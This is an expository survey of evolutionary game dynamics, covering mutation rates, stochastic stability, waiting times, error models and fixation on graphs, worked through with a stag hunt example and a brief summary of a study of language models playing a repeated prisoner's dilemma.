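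In *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*, Wang, Fu and colleagues placed one tit-for-tat player among 49 others who cooperated or defected unconditionally. For some ratios of cost to benefit, selection favoured tit-for-tat only when the two other types were present in suitable proportions. The recipe misses this dependence on the mixture because it tests each mutant only against uniform residents.

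### Higher mutation rates

When the rare-mutation limit does not apply, the natural measure of a strategy's success is its abundance, meaning its average share of the population over all states. *Strategy Abundance in 2×2 Games for Arbitrary Mutation Rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2009) shows that when there are two strategies, the one that wins the head-to-head test is also more abundant. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* reports that this holds for many processes at any mutation rate and intensity of selection, provided the two strategies mutate into each other at the same rate.

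The stag hunt shows why. When four of the ten players hunt stag, they earn 1.33 less than the others, but when four hunt hare, they earn 0.22 more. With four players, hare therefore does 1.56 better relative to its rival than stag does. D_i + D_(N−i) has the same value for every i, so the same strategy has this advantage at every number of players. Under the Fermi rule, that strategy is always more likely to gain a player, and less likely to lose one, than its rival would be with the same number. Mutation affects both strategies equally, so it cannot reverse the ranking.

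It does bring the abundances closer together. In the table above, hare hunters remain in the majority throughout, but their average share falls from 97 to 70 per cent.

With more strategies, the mutation rate can change the ranking. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* gives a condition for large populations under weak selection. Let a_ki be the payoff of strategy k against strategy i, and let u be the probability that an offspring takes one of the n strategies at random instead of copying its parent. Selection favours strategy k, in the sense that its abundance exceeds 1/n, if

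L_k + Nu H_k > 0

where

L_k = (1/n) Σ (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii), summed over all i

H_k = strategy k's average payoff against all n strategies − the mean of these averages

L_k decides the result when mutations are so rare that only two strategies compete at a time, and H_k decides it when mutations are so common that all strategies are always present in nearly equal numbers. To rank two strategies, one compares their values of L_k + NuH_k.

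The three repeated-game strategies make a useful example if the game lasts 20 rounds and tit-for-tat has no complexity cost. L is then 11.7 for tit-for-tat, 8.3 for always-defect and −20 for always-cooperate. But always-defect has the higher average payoff against all three strategies, by 5/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore the most abundant only if

11.7 − 8.3 > (5/3)Nu

or Nu < 2. In a population of 1,000, it loses first place once more than one offspring in 500 takes a random strategy. Frequent mutation keeps supplying unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit and tit-for-tat players do not.

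*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports the opposite effect on cooperation, so the result for three strategies does not hold in general, and other strategy sets need their own calculations.

### Two recent uses of the recipe

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares a finite-population baseline with the play of language models. Five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompts stated the payoffs as penalties, and the researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran 10,000 games across five languages.

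The baseline had 100 imitators with β = 0.1. It added a fourth strategy to the three above, win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. Multiplying the payoffs by λ has the same effect as multiplying β by λ. At the smallest λ the four strategies were close to drift, and at the largest the population was almost always defecting. Always-defect had a larger share at the largest λ than at the smallest in all 80 parameter settings that Han and colleagues tried.

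The language models moved the other way on average. From λ = 0.25 upwards, their play resembled always-defect in 26 to 31 per cent of cases, compared with 45 to 100 per cent in the baseline. GPT and Grok accounted for most of this difference. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent across the scales, while Claude's ranged only from 37 to 45 per cent.

Han and colleagues rightly call the gap descriptive. The baseline describes strategies that replace one another through imitation, whereas the models in the experiment were fixed and did not undergo selection. The strategy labels are also approximate, since about 95 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not match any of the four rules exactly. The comparison shows that a larger payoff scale does not affect these models the way stronger selection affects a population of imitators, but it does not test the rare-mutation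 recipe.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to an ultimatum game with 100 human proposers, 100 human receivers and some AI agents whose strategies never change. Human proposers offer either a half or a tenth of the sum, and human receivers demand one or the other. A single AI receiver that always demands half was enough to make both human groups fair at β = 0.1, but about 58 were needed at β = 100.

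In this model, however, humans can also copy the AI agents. If every human receiver demands a tenth, the demand for half is still present among the AI receivers and can spread to humans without mutation. This breaks the recipe's requirement that a strategy no human plays stays absent among humans. In the true rare-mutation limit, even one AI receiver would eventually lead all human receivers to demand half at any finite β, though this could take extremely long under strong selection. The figure of 58 therefore depends on an approximation that does not fit the model.

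## Finding the state that prevails when mistakes are rare

Under the Moran process and the Fermi rule, a strategy can spread by chance even when its payoff is lower than its rival's. In most of the models that economists used in the early 1990s to study long-run behavior, players instead switch to the strategy with the higher payoff and do otherwise only by mistake, with a small probability ε. These mistakes act as mutations, and occasionally they move the population from one convention to the other.

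Foster and Young (1990) pointed out in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy does not capture long-run stability under random disturbances. Hunting stag and hunting hare are both evolutionarily stable, but the population may spend nearly all its time at one of them. A state is stochastically stable if its share of time in the stationary distribution stays above zero as ε goes to zero.

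### Four errors against seven

In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), every player meets every other player, and the strategy with the higher average payoff gains players in the next period. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) reviews this model and uses the same stag hunt as an example.

In a population of ten, hunting stag gives a higher payoff than hunting hare only if at least seven players hunt stag. If three players in an all-stag population switch to hare by mistake, seven stag hunters remain and the population recovers. A fourth mistake leaves six, and the population moves to all-hare. Moving back to all-stag takes seven mistakes. When the mistake rate ε is small, four mistakes are far more likely than seven, so all-hare prevails, although everyone would get a higher payoff if they all hunted stag.

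The share of time spent at each convention is easy to calculate if everyone adopts the better-paid strategy at once and each player then errs independently with probability ε. The chance of leaving all-stag in a given period is about 210ε⁴, because there are 210 ways to choose four players out of ten. The chance of leaving all-hare is about 120ε⁷. The population is therefore at stag in about (120/210)ε³ of all periods. The exact share is 0.07 per cent at ε = 0.1 and about six periods in ten million at ε = 0.01. Hare would still prevail in the limit if the coefficients 120 and 210 were different, because ε³ goes to zero whatever fixed number multiplies it.

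In a large population, a share x* of the players must switch by mistake for the population to leave all-hare, and a share 1 − x* for it to leave all-stag, so the risk-dominant strategy prevails. In the population of ten, stag would prevail if catching a stag paid more than 6.75, the same threshold as in the head-to-head test.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion with players who know less. Each player chooses the best reply to incomplete information about others' past choices. Suppose that a player in the stag hunt recalls four past choices. If three were stag, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.75 and is the better choice. If only two were, its expected payoff falls to 2.5 and hunting hare is better. Three mistakes can therefore start a move away from hare, while two can start a move away from stag.

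### Counting errors with trees

With more than two stable states, the population can take indirect routes, and comparing states in pairs is no longer enough. The general method has four steps:

1. Find the stable sets of the error-free process. These are usually single states that the population never leaves without an error, but a set can also be a cycle of states.
2. For every ordered pair of stable sets, find the smallest number of errors that can take the population from one to the other.
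3. For each stable set X, draw every possible X-tree. An X-tree has one arrow out of each of the other stable sets, and following the arrows from any of them leads to X. Add up the errors on the arrows.
4. Choose the set whose cheapest tree has the lowest total. If several sets tie, all of them are stochastically stable.

The method uses an exact formula for the stationary distribution, which Miękisz credits to Freidlin and Wentzell. The share of time spent at a state X is proportional to a sum over all the X-trees on the full set of states, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. Every error contributes a factor of ε, so a tree with m errors contributes a term of order ε^m. As ε goes to zero, the terms with the fewest errors outweigh all the others.

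With two stable states, each tree is a single arrow. The all-hare tree is the arrow from stag to hare, which takes four errors, and the all-stag tree is the arrow from hare to stag, which takes seven. A low total means a state is easy to reach from elsewhere. Being hard to leave also helps a state, because every other state's tree must include an arrow out of it, which raises that tree's total.

### A third quarry

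Suppose the ten hunters can also hunt boar, with these payoffs:

| | against stag | against boar | against hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag earns | 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Boar earns | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Hare earns | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Pairwise risk dominance is cyclic. When two strategies are equally common, boar has a higher average payoff than hare (3.5 to 3), stag has a higher one than boar (4.25 to 3.25), and hare has a higher one than stag (3 to 2.5).

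Suppose one randomly chosen player at a time switches to the best reply to the other nine, or errs with probability ε. Without errors, the only stable sets are the three states in which everyone hunts the same animal. Three boar hunters are enough to disrupt all-hare, because a hare hunter who sees three boar hunters and six hare hunters would earn 3.17 by hunting boar. Three stag hunters are enough to disrupt all-boar, because a boar hunter who sees them would earn 4 from stag and 3.67 from boar. Disrupting all-stag takes four hare hunters. In each case, one fewer error is not enough, whichever strategies the errors introduce.

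With three stable states, each has three possible trees. The cheapest are:

| Final state | Cheapest tree | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| All stag | hare → boar → stag | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| All hare | boar → stag → hare | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| All boar | stag → hare → boar | 4 + 3 = 7 |

Stag therefore prevails. Without boar, hare would prevail under this rule too, because leaving all-hare would take six errors and leaving all-stag would take four. Leaving all-hare takes six errors here instead of seven because a hare hunter who sees six stag hunters can work out that joining them would give a payoff of 3.33. The option of hunting boar changes the long-run outcome, even though the population spends almost no time hunting boar in the limit. Stag prevails by a margin of one error, so the share of time spent away from stag falls only in proportion to ε.

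### Radius and coradius

With K stable sets, each state has K^(K−2) trees, which is 16 for four sets and 100 million for ten. Algorithms can find the tree with the fewest mistakes without listing them all, but proving a result for a whole class of games requires a simpler method. Ellison's (2000) *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…* provides a shortcut that requires only two numbers for a candidate state.

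The radius is the smallest number of errors that can take the population out of the candidate's basin of attraction, meaning the states from which the error-free process is certain to return to the candidate. The coradius is the smallest number of errors that is enough to reach the candidate from every starting state. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the candidate is the only stochastically stable state. This is because any tree that leads to a rival can be turned into one that leads to the candidate by adding a path from the rival to the candidate and removing the arrow out of the candidate. The new tree requires fewer errors, since the added path requires at most the coradius and the removed arrow required at least the radius.

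In the original stag hunt under average payoffs, all-hare has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4, so it passes the test. In the game with boar, all-stag prevails but fails the test, because its radius is 4 and its coradius is 6. The path from all-hare with the fewest errors takes three to reach boar and three more to reach stag.

Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of every intermediate stable set on the path, which here gives 6 − 3 = 3. This is below the radius of 4, so the modified test identifies stag as the state that prevails when mistakes are rare. The subtraction makes sense because the six errors need not happen together. The population can settle at boar after three errors and stay there until the next three occur, which makes the transition to stag faster.

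Ellison uses the method to extend the result on risk dominance to games with any number of strategies. A strategy is ½-dominant if it is the best reply whenever at least half of the others play it. Reaching it takes errors by at most about half the population, and leaving it takes more than that. In the game with boar, no strategy is ½-dominant, because each one loses to another when the two are equally common.

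Ellison's test does not always identify the stochastically stable sets. *A 'Dual'-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* gives a necessary and sufficient condition that can identify them in some cases where the test finds none or finds only a larger group that contains them.

### Why noisy copying can give a different answer

In the rare-mutation method, every move between uniform states takes one mutation, which then fixes with a probability that does not depend on the mutation rate. All the trees therefore require the same number of mutations, and the fixation probabilities determine how much time the population spends in each state. In the stag hunt under the Fermi rule with β = 0.5, the population spends about 3 per cent of its time in all-stag however rare mutation becomes, so both states are stochastically stable. If, apart from mutations, the population always moves towards the better-paid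 strategy, only all-hare is stochastically stable.

The two approaches can also favour opposite states. Suppose catching a stag pays 6.5 in a population of 100. Leaving all-hare then takes 47 errors and leaving all-stag takes 54, so stag prevails in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. But hare prevails in a Moran process with rare mutation and fitness equal to payoff plus 1, the kind of process that Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues studied in 2006. The results differ because payoff sizes affect the odds of every step in the Moran process, whereas error counts depend only on which strategy earns more in each state.

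Error counts are whole numbers, so they can also be equal when fixation probabilities differ. In a population of 11 with a stag reward of 7, it takes six errors to leave either convention. If everyone revises at once, the population spends half its time at each. But under the Fermi rule with β = 0.5, a lone stag hunter is 2.1 times as likely to take over as a lone hare hunter.

Error counting is the more natural model when people can see which strategy has the highest payoff and usually choose it. The fixation approach fits better when the next step is uncertain despite a clear payoff advantage, as in reproduction. The choice also depends on the form of the mistakes and on how long the population takes to reach its long-run behaviour.

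### When each player meets only one opponent

Kandori, Mailath and Rob compare strategies by their average payoffs over all possible opponents. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, instead pair the players at random and compare the average payoff each strategy actually earned. Under this rule, the efficient convention prevails in two-strategy coordination games as mistakes become rare, even if the other convention is risk-dominant.

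Leaving all-hare takes only two errors, because the two players who hunt stag by mistake may be partnered with each other. Stag then earns an average of 5 against 3 for hare, so the number of stag hunters grows, and further favourable pairings can take it to ten.

Unlucky pairings can also help hare, but only after more errors. With two hare hunters among ten players, the worst pairing for stag matches both of them with stag hunters. The other six stag hunters earn 5 each, so the eight stag hunters average 3.75. With three hare hunters, only four of the seven stag hunters have a partner who hunts stag, and the average falls to 2.86. Leaving all-stag therefore takes three errors, while leaving all-hare takes two, so stag prevails when mistakes are rare.

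The same calculation for other population sizes gives:

| Population size | Errors to leave all-hare | Errors to leave all-stag | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Hare |
| 4 or 6 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 8 or 10 | 2 | 3 | Stag |
| 100 | 2 | 29 | Stag |

The result of Robson and Vega-Redondo thus holds only when the population is large enough. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, proves that the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable whenever N is below (2a − b − c)/(a − c). This limit is 3.5 for the stag hunt, but other payoffs can make it arbitrarily large. For example, it would be 32 if the payoff for catching a stag were 3.1 instead of 5.

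Counting errors ignores how unlikely a lucky pairing is, because its probability does not shrink with ε. If the ten players meet for ten rounds before anyone revises, two stag hunters must be partners in at least seven to earn more than 3 on average. The chance of that is about 1 in 54,000, compared with 1 in 9 for a single round, but both cases count as two errors. With infinitely many rounds, pairing luck disappears and the model becomes Kandori, Mailath and Rob's, in which hare prevails. The answer therefore depends on whether mistakes become rare before or after the number of rounds becomes large. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016) examine the effect of the small remaining randomness when there are many matches between revisions in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*.

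### Small but fixed error rates

A larger population can have the same effect as more rounds. Miękisz fixes a low error rate and lets N grow, with one player revising at a time. Luck in pairing then averages out, and in a large enough population almost everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy most of the time. For some games and error rates, the prevailing strategy changes from risk-dominant to efficient and then back as the population grows.

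The outcome depends on how many players revise at once. If everyone does, a single lucky meeting of two stag hunters converts the whole population, and the efficient strategy prevails in large populations. If only one player revises at a time, the same meeting adds at most one stag hunter, so stag hunters must keep getting lucky matches for many steps.

At a fixed error rate, a large population is also almost never exactly uniform. If 1,000 players all revise in the same round with ε = 0.01, the chance that none of them errs is about 0.00004. Miękisz therefore calls a state "ensemble stable" if the population spends almost all its time in that state or slightly disturbed versions of it.

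Stochastic stability and ensemble stability can select different states. In one of Miękisz's examples, players on a grid choose among strategies A, B and C, play their four neighbours, and are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. As the noise disappears in a population of fixed size, B and C each prevail half the time. At a low fixed noise level in a large enough population, almost everyone plays C. When everyone plays C, a single player who switches to A or B loses 4. When everyone plays B, a single player loses 4 by switching to C but 8 by switching to A. Likely states close to all-C therefore far outnumber those close to all-B.

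## Checking waiting times and assumptions about mistakes

Ten hunters who adopt the better-paid strategy, except for rare mistakes, will hunt hare in the long run. Even if this prediction is correct, it can be useless because that outcome may take too long to arrive. The prediction can also be wrong if people make more mistakes under one convention than under the other.

### The wait in a well-mixed population

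Suppose all ten hunt stag, and each errs independently with probability ε = 0.01 per period. Moving the population to hare takes four simultaneous errors, which have a chance of about 210 × 0.01⁴, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the average wait is about 5 × 10⁵ periods. Moving back takes seven, which have a chance of about 120 × 0.01⁷, so the average wait is about 10¹² periods. If the hunters go out once a day, they will keep hunting stag for more than 1,300 years on average, even though all-stag is not stochastically stable.

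Larger populations wait far longer at the same error rate:

| N | Errors to leave all-stag | Average wait | Errors to leave all-hare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 × 10⁵ | 7 | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 8 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 13 | 1 × 10²¹ |
| 50 | 20 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 31 | 4 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 100 | 40 | 1 × 10⁵² | 61 | 2 × 10⁹⁴ |

On average, each additional hunter multiplies the wait at all-stag by about 3.2. More frequent mistakes shorten the wait, but it remains long in large populations. With ε = 0.1, ten hunters leave all-stag after 78 periods on average, but a hundred take about 3 × 10¹⁴.

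Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) gives the general rule that, for small ε, the wait for the risk-dominant convention is of order ε^(−m). Here m is (N − 1)q* rounded up, and q* is the share of opponents who must play the risk-dominant strategy before it becomes the best reply. For hare, q* is 0.4. Kandori, Mailath and Rob acknowledged the problem of long waits and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard. So many people use QWERTY that individuals switching independently will not replace it within any reasonable time, even if a better layout exists.

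These waiting times depend on mistakes being independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 periods a bad season makes half of the hunters switch at the same time. All-stag then lasts at most about 1,000 periods on average, however large the population is, because half is more than the 40 per cent needed to move the population away from stag. The same shock cannot bring the population back, because that requires more than 60 per cent of the hunters to switch.

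### Neighbours on a circle

The long waits arise because every hunter responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, kept the mistakes and best replies but changed who meets whom. Under uniform matching in a large population, history largely determines what people do. When players interact with a few neighbours, the risk-dominant convention can take over soon enough to be relevant in practice.

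Put the hunters on a circle, let each hunt only with the two people next to it, and let one random hunter at a time revise its choice. Then all-stag breaks down as follows:

1. One hunter switches to hare by mistake.
2. If one of its neighbours revises next, that neighbour sees one stag hunter and one hare hunter. Stag pays 2.5 on average and hare pays 3, so it switches too.
3. Each of the two now has a hare hunter beside it and has no reason to switch back.
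4. The stag hunters at both ends of the pair are in the position of the neighbour in step 2, so the group grows until it covers the circle.

The process fails if the first hunter corrects its mistake before either of its two neighbours revises, so it succeeds about two times out of three. With ε = 0.01, a lasting pair appears after about 150 individual revisions, or 15 rounds for ten hunters. It then spreads around the circle in another four or five rounds. In a well-mixed population that revises in the same way, ten hunters would need about 210,000 rounds to leave all-stag.

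In a larger circle, groups of hare hunters start in many places at once. Half of the population hunts hare after roughly ten rounds, whether there are 1,000 hunters or a million.

Leaving all-hare is much harder. If each hunter has k neighbours on either side, k adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread of hare, but Weidenholzer shows that at least N/(k + 1) mistakes, rounded down, are needed to stop hare from spreading back. Only the second number grows with the population size N. Hare is certain to prevail as mistakes become rare if N exceeds (k + 1)², and the wait is at most of order ε^(−k).

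### Which networks are slow

In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, Montanari and Saberi find that play converges to equilibrium slowly on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly on poorly connected, low-dimensional ones, such as a circle or a grid.

In the stag hunt, distant links slow the spread of hare hunting. On a circle, a stag hunter beside a large enough group of hare hunters has half of its neighbours in that group. On a random network where everyone has ten neighbours, an outsider linked to one member of a small group is usually linked to no other member, so it has one hare hunter among its neighbours and needs at least five before hare is strictly better. Distant links speed up the spread of disease, by contrast, because one contact can be enough to infect someone.

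*Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, by Kreindler and Young (2011), cautions that a wait that does not grow with N can still be very long. Montanari and Saberi let the noise go to zero, and then even one player takes an extremely long time to switch while all its neighbours keep to the old convention. Ellison's waits are short only if mistakes are rare but not vanishingly rare.

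### Fast change without neighbourhoods

Kreindler and Young show that a well-mixed population can also change quickly if it is noisy enough. They use logit choice, which applies the Fermi function to the payoffs a player would get from each strategy. A player who would earn Δ more from stag than from hare chooses stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Unlike an imitator, a player using logit choice can choose a strategy that nobody else uses. Players make an error less often when it would reduce their payoff more.

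In their standard game, two players who keep the old action earn 1 each, two who adopt the new one earn 1 + α each, and a mismatch pays nothing. When everyone uses the old action, a player errs with probability 1/(1 + e^β). If β is at most 2, any positive α makes the wait bounded at every population size. If β is above 2, a sufficient condition is

α > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2

| Error rate at the old convention | Advantage α that guarantees a fast change |
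|---|---|
| 12% or more | Any |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 620% |

With little noise, the average dynamics have three rest points: one near the old convention, one near the new one, and a tipping point between them. The population leaves the old convention only if many errors coincide, which becomes exponentially rarer as N grows. More noise brings the first rest point and the tipping point together until both vanish. The population then moves steadily towards the new convention without needing such a coincidence. At an error rate of about 5 per cent, and with a large enough advantage for the new convention, Kreindler and Young find waits of around 20 to 50 periods, where each player revises once per period on average.

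The "advantage" refers to risk dominance, not the payoff at the convention. In the stag hunt, a mistake lowers a hunter's payoff by 3 when everyone else hunts hare and by 2 when everyone else hunts stag, so hare has an advantage of 3/2 − 1, or 50 per cent, although its payoff is lower. A large population of hunters who follow the logit rule leaves the stag convention quickly if the error rate there is above about 6 per cent. Just above that level, about 98 per cent of them end up hunting hare. At an error rate of 27 per cent, the population still leaves quickly, but only about 65 per cent end up hunting hare.

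Limited information can have a similar effect. Kreindler and Young describe a result by William Sandholm about players who best respond to a small random sample. A hunter who looks at two others chooses hare if at least one of them hunts hare. If a share x of a large population hunts hare, the chance of this is 2x − x², which is greater than x when x is between 0 and 1. If 1 per cent hunt hare at first, 72 per cent do after seven rounds in which everyone revises.

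### Error rates that depend on the state

The second objection applies no matter how long the process runs. Kandori, Mailath and Rob assume the same error rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman question this assumption in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996), because people who experiment deliberately should do so less when they are already doing well.

Suppose hunters err with probability ε when hare has the higher payoff and with probability ε² when stag does. The population still leaves all-hare with probability about 120ε⁷, but it now leaves all-stag with probability about 210ε⁸, which is smaller when ε is small. With ε = 0.01, the population spends about 98 per cent of its time at all-stag, and this share approaches 100 per cent as ε goes to zero.

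More generally, let the error rate at stag be ε^a. The chance of leaving stag is then of order ε^(4a), so stag prevails if 4a > 7, or a > 1.75. In a large population the threshold falls to 1.5, as in Bergin and Lipman's example, which has the same barrier. If a = 1.75, the chance of leaving either convention is of order ε⁷, and the population divides its time between them. Multiplying one of the error rates by a constant can then produce any division.

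Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers every finite model of this kind. Some choice of error rates that all go to zero will select any given mixture of stable states that the error-free process allows. To see why, suppose that errors stop at one stable state but continue everywhere else. The population eventually reaches that state and stays there. This works for each stable state, and shifting the error rates gradually from one such extreme to another produces all the mixtures in between. Bergin and Lipman prove the last step with a fixed-point theorem.

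The theorem requires the error rates to approach zero at different speeds, because a fixed ratio between them has no effect in the limit. At realistic error rates, however, a fixed ratio can reverse the prediction. If hunters err 10 per cent of the time at hare and 1 per cent at stag, the population spends about 82 per cent of its time at stag.

### Errors that fall with their cost

Bergin and Lipman's theorem does not establish that real error rates vary in the way needed to overturn risk dominance. In *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, van Damme and Weibull (2000) derive the rates from a model in which avoiding mistakes takes effort. A player chooses its error probability ε, pays an effort cost δ(ε − ln ε) in one of their examples, and loses l whenever it errs. The cost of perfect control is infinite. The best choice balances the two:

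ε = δ/(δ + l)

With δ = 0.02, hunters err 0.99 per cent of the time at all-stag, where an error lowers the payoff by 2, and 0.66 per cent of the time at all-hare, where it lowers the payoff by 3. All-hare therefore takes more errors to leave, and each error is less likely. The same is true of the risk-dominant convention in every symmetric two-strategy coordination game, because a mistake always lowers the payoff more there.

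In other games, van Damme and Weibull need extra conditions to ensure that all error rates fall to zero at the same speed. One is that different groups of players have similar control costs. Suppose two groups prefer different conventions and only the second makes mistakes. In one of their examples, upsetting the first group's favourite takes errors in two thirds of a sample, and upsetting the second group's takes errors in one third, so the first group's favourite prevails.

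In *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, Kolstad argues that risk dominance is restored because players consider payoff losses when they choose their error rates, not because of the control costs. This assumption is the main point of disagreement in the stag hunt. Hunters earn 5 at stag and 3 at hare, so they err more at hare if dissatisfaction causes errors. But they lose 2 by erring at stag and 3 by erring at hare, so they err more at stag if carelessness causes errors. Van Damme and Weibull analyse only errors caused by carelessness, so their result does not answer Bergin and Lipman's argument about experimentation.

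In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) asks which kinds of noise always select the risk-dominant strategy. Let the log-odds of choosing stag over hare be βg(Δ), where g never decreases and g(0) = 0. The risk-dominant strategy always prevails in large populations as β grows if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), meaning that people respond to a payoff advantage in the same way whichever strategy has it. Without this symmetry, the other strategy prevails in at least one coordination game.

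When one player revises at a time, the sum of g(Δ) over the possible numbers of stag hunters among the other players decides the outcome. For ten hunters, Δ runs from −3 to 2 in nine equal steps:

| Number of the nine others hunting stag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | −3.00 | −2.44 | −1.89 | −1.33 | −0.78 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.44 | 2.00 |

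With a constant error rate, only the sign of Δ matters, and hare is favoured because Δ is negative in six states and positive in four. Under logit choice the values themselves matter, and their sum of −5 also favours hare. Any other symmetric g favours hare too, because each positive value can be paired with a negative value of larger magnitude. Bergin and Lipman's example uses asymmetric errors, which give each of the four positive states a weight of a and each of the six negative states a weight of −1, so stag is favoured if a > 1.5.

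Logit errors go to zero at different speeds at the two conventions, roughly as e^(−2β) at stag and e^(−3β) at hare. Bergin and Lipman's theorem allows such a difference, but here it strengthens the case for hare. With logit choice, the tree method adds up payoff losses instead of counting errors. In the earlier game with boar, the smallest total loss for a tree that ends at all-stag is 2.5. Every tree that ends elsewhere has a total loss of at least 4.67, because it must include a way out of all-stag. Stag therefore prevails in that game under both kinds of error, although in other games the two can select different conventions.

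Another reply, which Weidenholzer credits to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, relies on local interaction. Suppose again that hunters err with probability ε² at stag and ε at hare, but now each interacts only with two neighbours on a circle. A single error at stag, which has a probability of order ε², is enough to start hare spreading. With ten hunters, leaving all-hare takes at least five errors, which have a probability of order ε⁵ or less, so hare prevails. A larger exponent at stag could reverse this for ten hunters, but for any fixed exponent hare prevails once the circle is large enough.

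### Which limit comes first

Stochastic stability takes the limit of infinite time first, then the limit of rare mistakes. The result is different if the time horizon is fixed. Over 10,000 periods, ten hunters who start at all-stag are almost certain to leave it at some point if ε = 0.1. The chance is about 2 per cent if ε = 0.01 and about two in a million if ε = 0.001. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction sharper, but it takes longer to apply, and as ε goes to zero with the horizon fixed, the population stays where it began. Letting N grow at a fixed error rate and horizon has the same effect in this model.

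Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan examined the order in which such limits are taken in 1995. Miękisz adds another quantity whose limit can matter, the chance that a player revises their strategy in a given period.

Error rates may also change over time. Bergin and Lipman cite another result of Blume's, in which the error rate at a state falls quickly with the number of visits to it. A convention that is common early on then becomes increasingly hard to leave, and several long-run outcomes are possible.

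### A checklist for claims of stochastic stability

1. **Horizon.** Estimate the chance per period of leaving the current convention, at an error rate that people plausibly have, and take its inverse. If the wait is longer than the game is likely to keep its present payoffs, the starting point predicts behaviour better than stochastic stability does.
2. **Population size.** Use the number of people whose choices each player responds to, which may be a village or a team instead of a country. Then repeat the estimate with twice that number, since a wait that is short for ten players can be hopeless for twenty.
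3. **Network.** Find the smallest group that could keep a new convention going while everyone else keeps the old one, and check whether the people next to it would join. A short wait in a large population usually needs such groups, unless noise is high or players see only small samples.
4. **Evidence on errors.** Measure error rates separately at each convention. Check whether they follow the payoff people already receive or the loss from a mistake, because in the stag hunt these point to opposite conventions. Check also whether people err independently, since a shared shock can replace a coincidence that would otherwise take millions of years.

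## Adding population structure

In the Moran process, any individual's offspring can replace anyone else. But offspring often stay close to their parents, and people mostly copy those they know. Evolutionary graph theory studies how such limits change fixation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak put each individual on a node of a network and let offspring move only along its links. Individuals still reproduce in proportion to fitness, but the offspring of a parent at node i replaces the individual at node j with probability w_ij. For each i, these probabilities sum to 1.

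In a well-mixed population, all the w_ij are equal. Unless stated otherwise, the mutant starts at a random node and has constant fitness r, while residents have fitness 1.

### When structure makes no difference

The temperature of node j is the sum of w_ij over all i. The hotter a node is, the more often neighbours' offspring replace its occupant. By the isothermal theorem, if all nodes have the same temperature, the fixation probability ρ is the same as in a well-mixed population.

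The proof compares the links out of the mutants' nodes with the links into them. Suppose mutants occupy m nodes, and let F be the total fitness of the population. The number of mutants rises with probability r × out/F, where "out" is the total weight of links from mutants to residents. It falls with probability in/F, where "in" is the total weight of links from residents to mutants. The weights leaving the m nodes add up to m. Temperatures average 1, so if they are equal, each is 1 and the weights arriving at the m nodes also add up to m. Links between two mutants count in both totals, so subtracting them from each gives out = in. The ratio γ is therefore 1/r wherever the mutants are, and the product formula gives the usual ρ.

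The theorem covers circles, square grids that wrap around at their borders, and any other network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and chooses among them at random. Lieberman and colleagues also prove the converse, that any network in this model with the well-mixed ρ at every r must satisfy the theorem's condition.

The theorem does not cover the time to fixation. With r = 1.1 and N = 100, a successful mutant takes roughly 60 generations to fix in a well-mixed population but about 800 on a circle, where mutants can spread only at the two ends of their block.

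Two papers from 2026 show what happens when other assumptions fail. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, study individuals that always replace a neighbour of the other type if they have one. In a well-mixed population, almost any resident that reproduces early on then eliminates the lone mutant, and

ρ = 1/(1 + 1/r)^(N − 1)

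For r = 1.1 and N = 10, the fixation probability ρ is 0.003, compared with 0.148 in the ordinary Moran process. On a large circle, where only two residents border the mutant, ρ falls only from 0.091 to 0.048 for the same r. Networks with equal temperatures can now have very different values of ρ. With r = 1.5 and four neighbours each, ρ is below 0.2 per cent on a grid of 100 but above 7 per cent on a chain of small clusters.

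*Genotype specificity and spatial arrangement govern the direction and magnitude of selection* (2026) lets fitness vary from site to site on circles and square grids. A beneficial mutant's fixation probability ρ rises if the variation affects only residents, rises less if it affects both types equally, and usually falls if it affects only mutants.

### Amplifiers and suppressors

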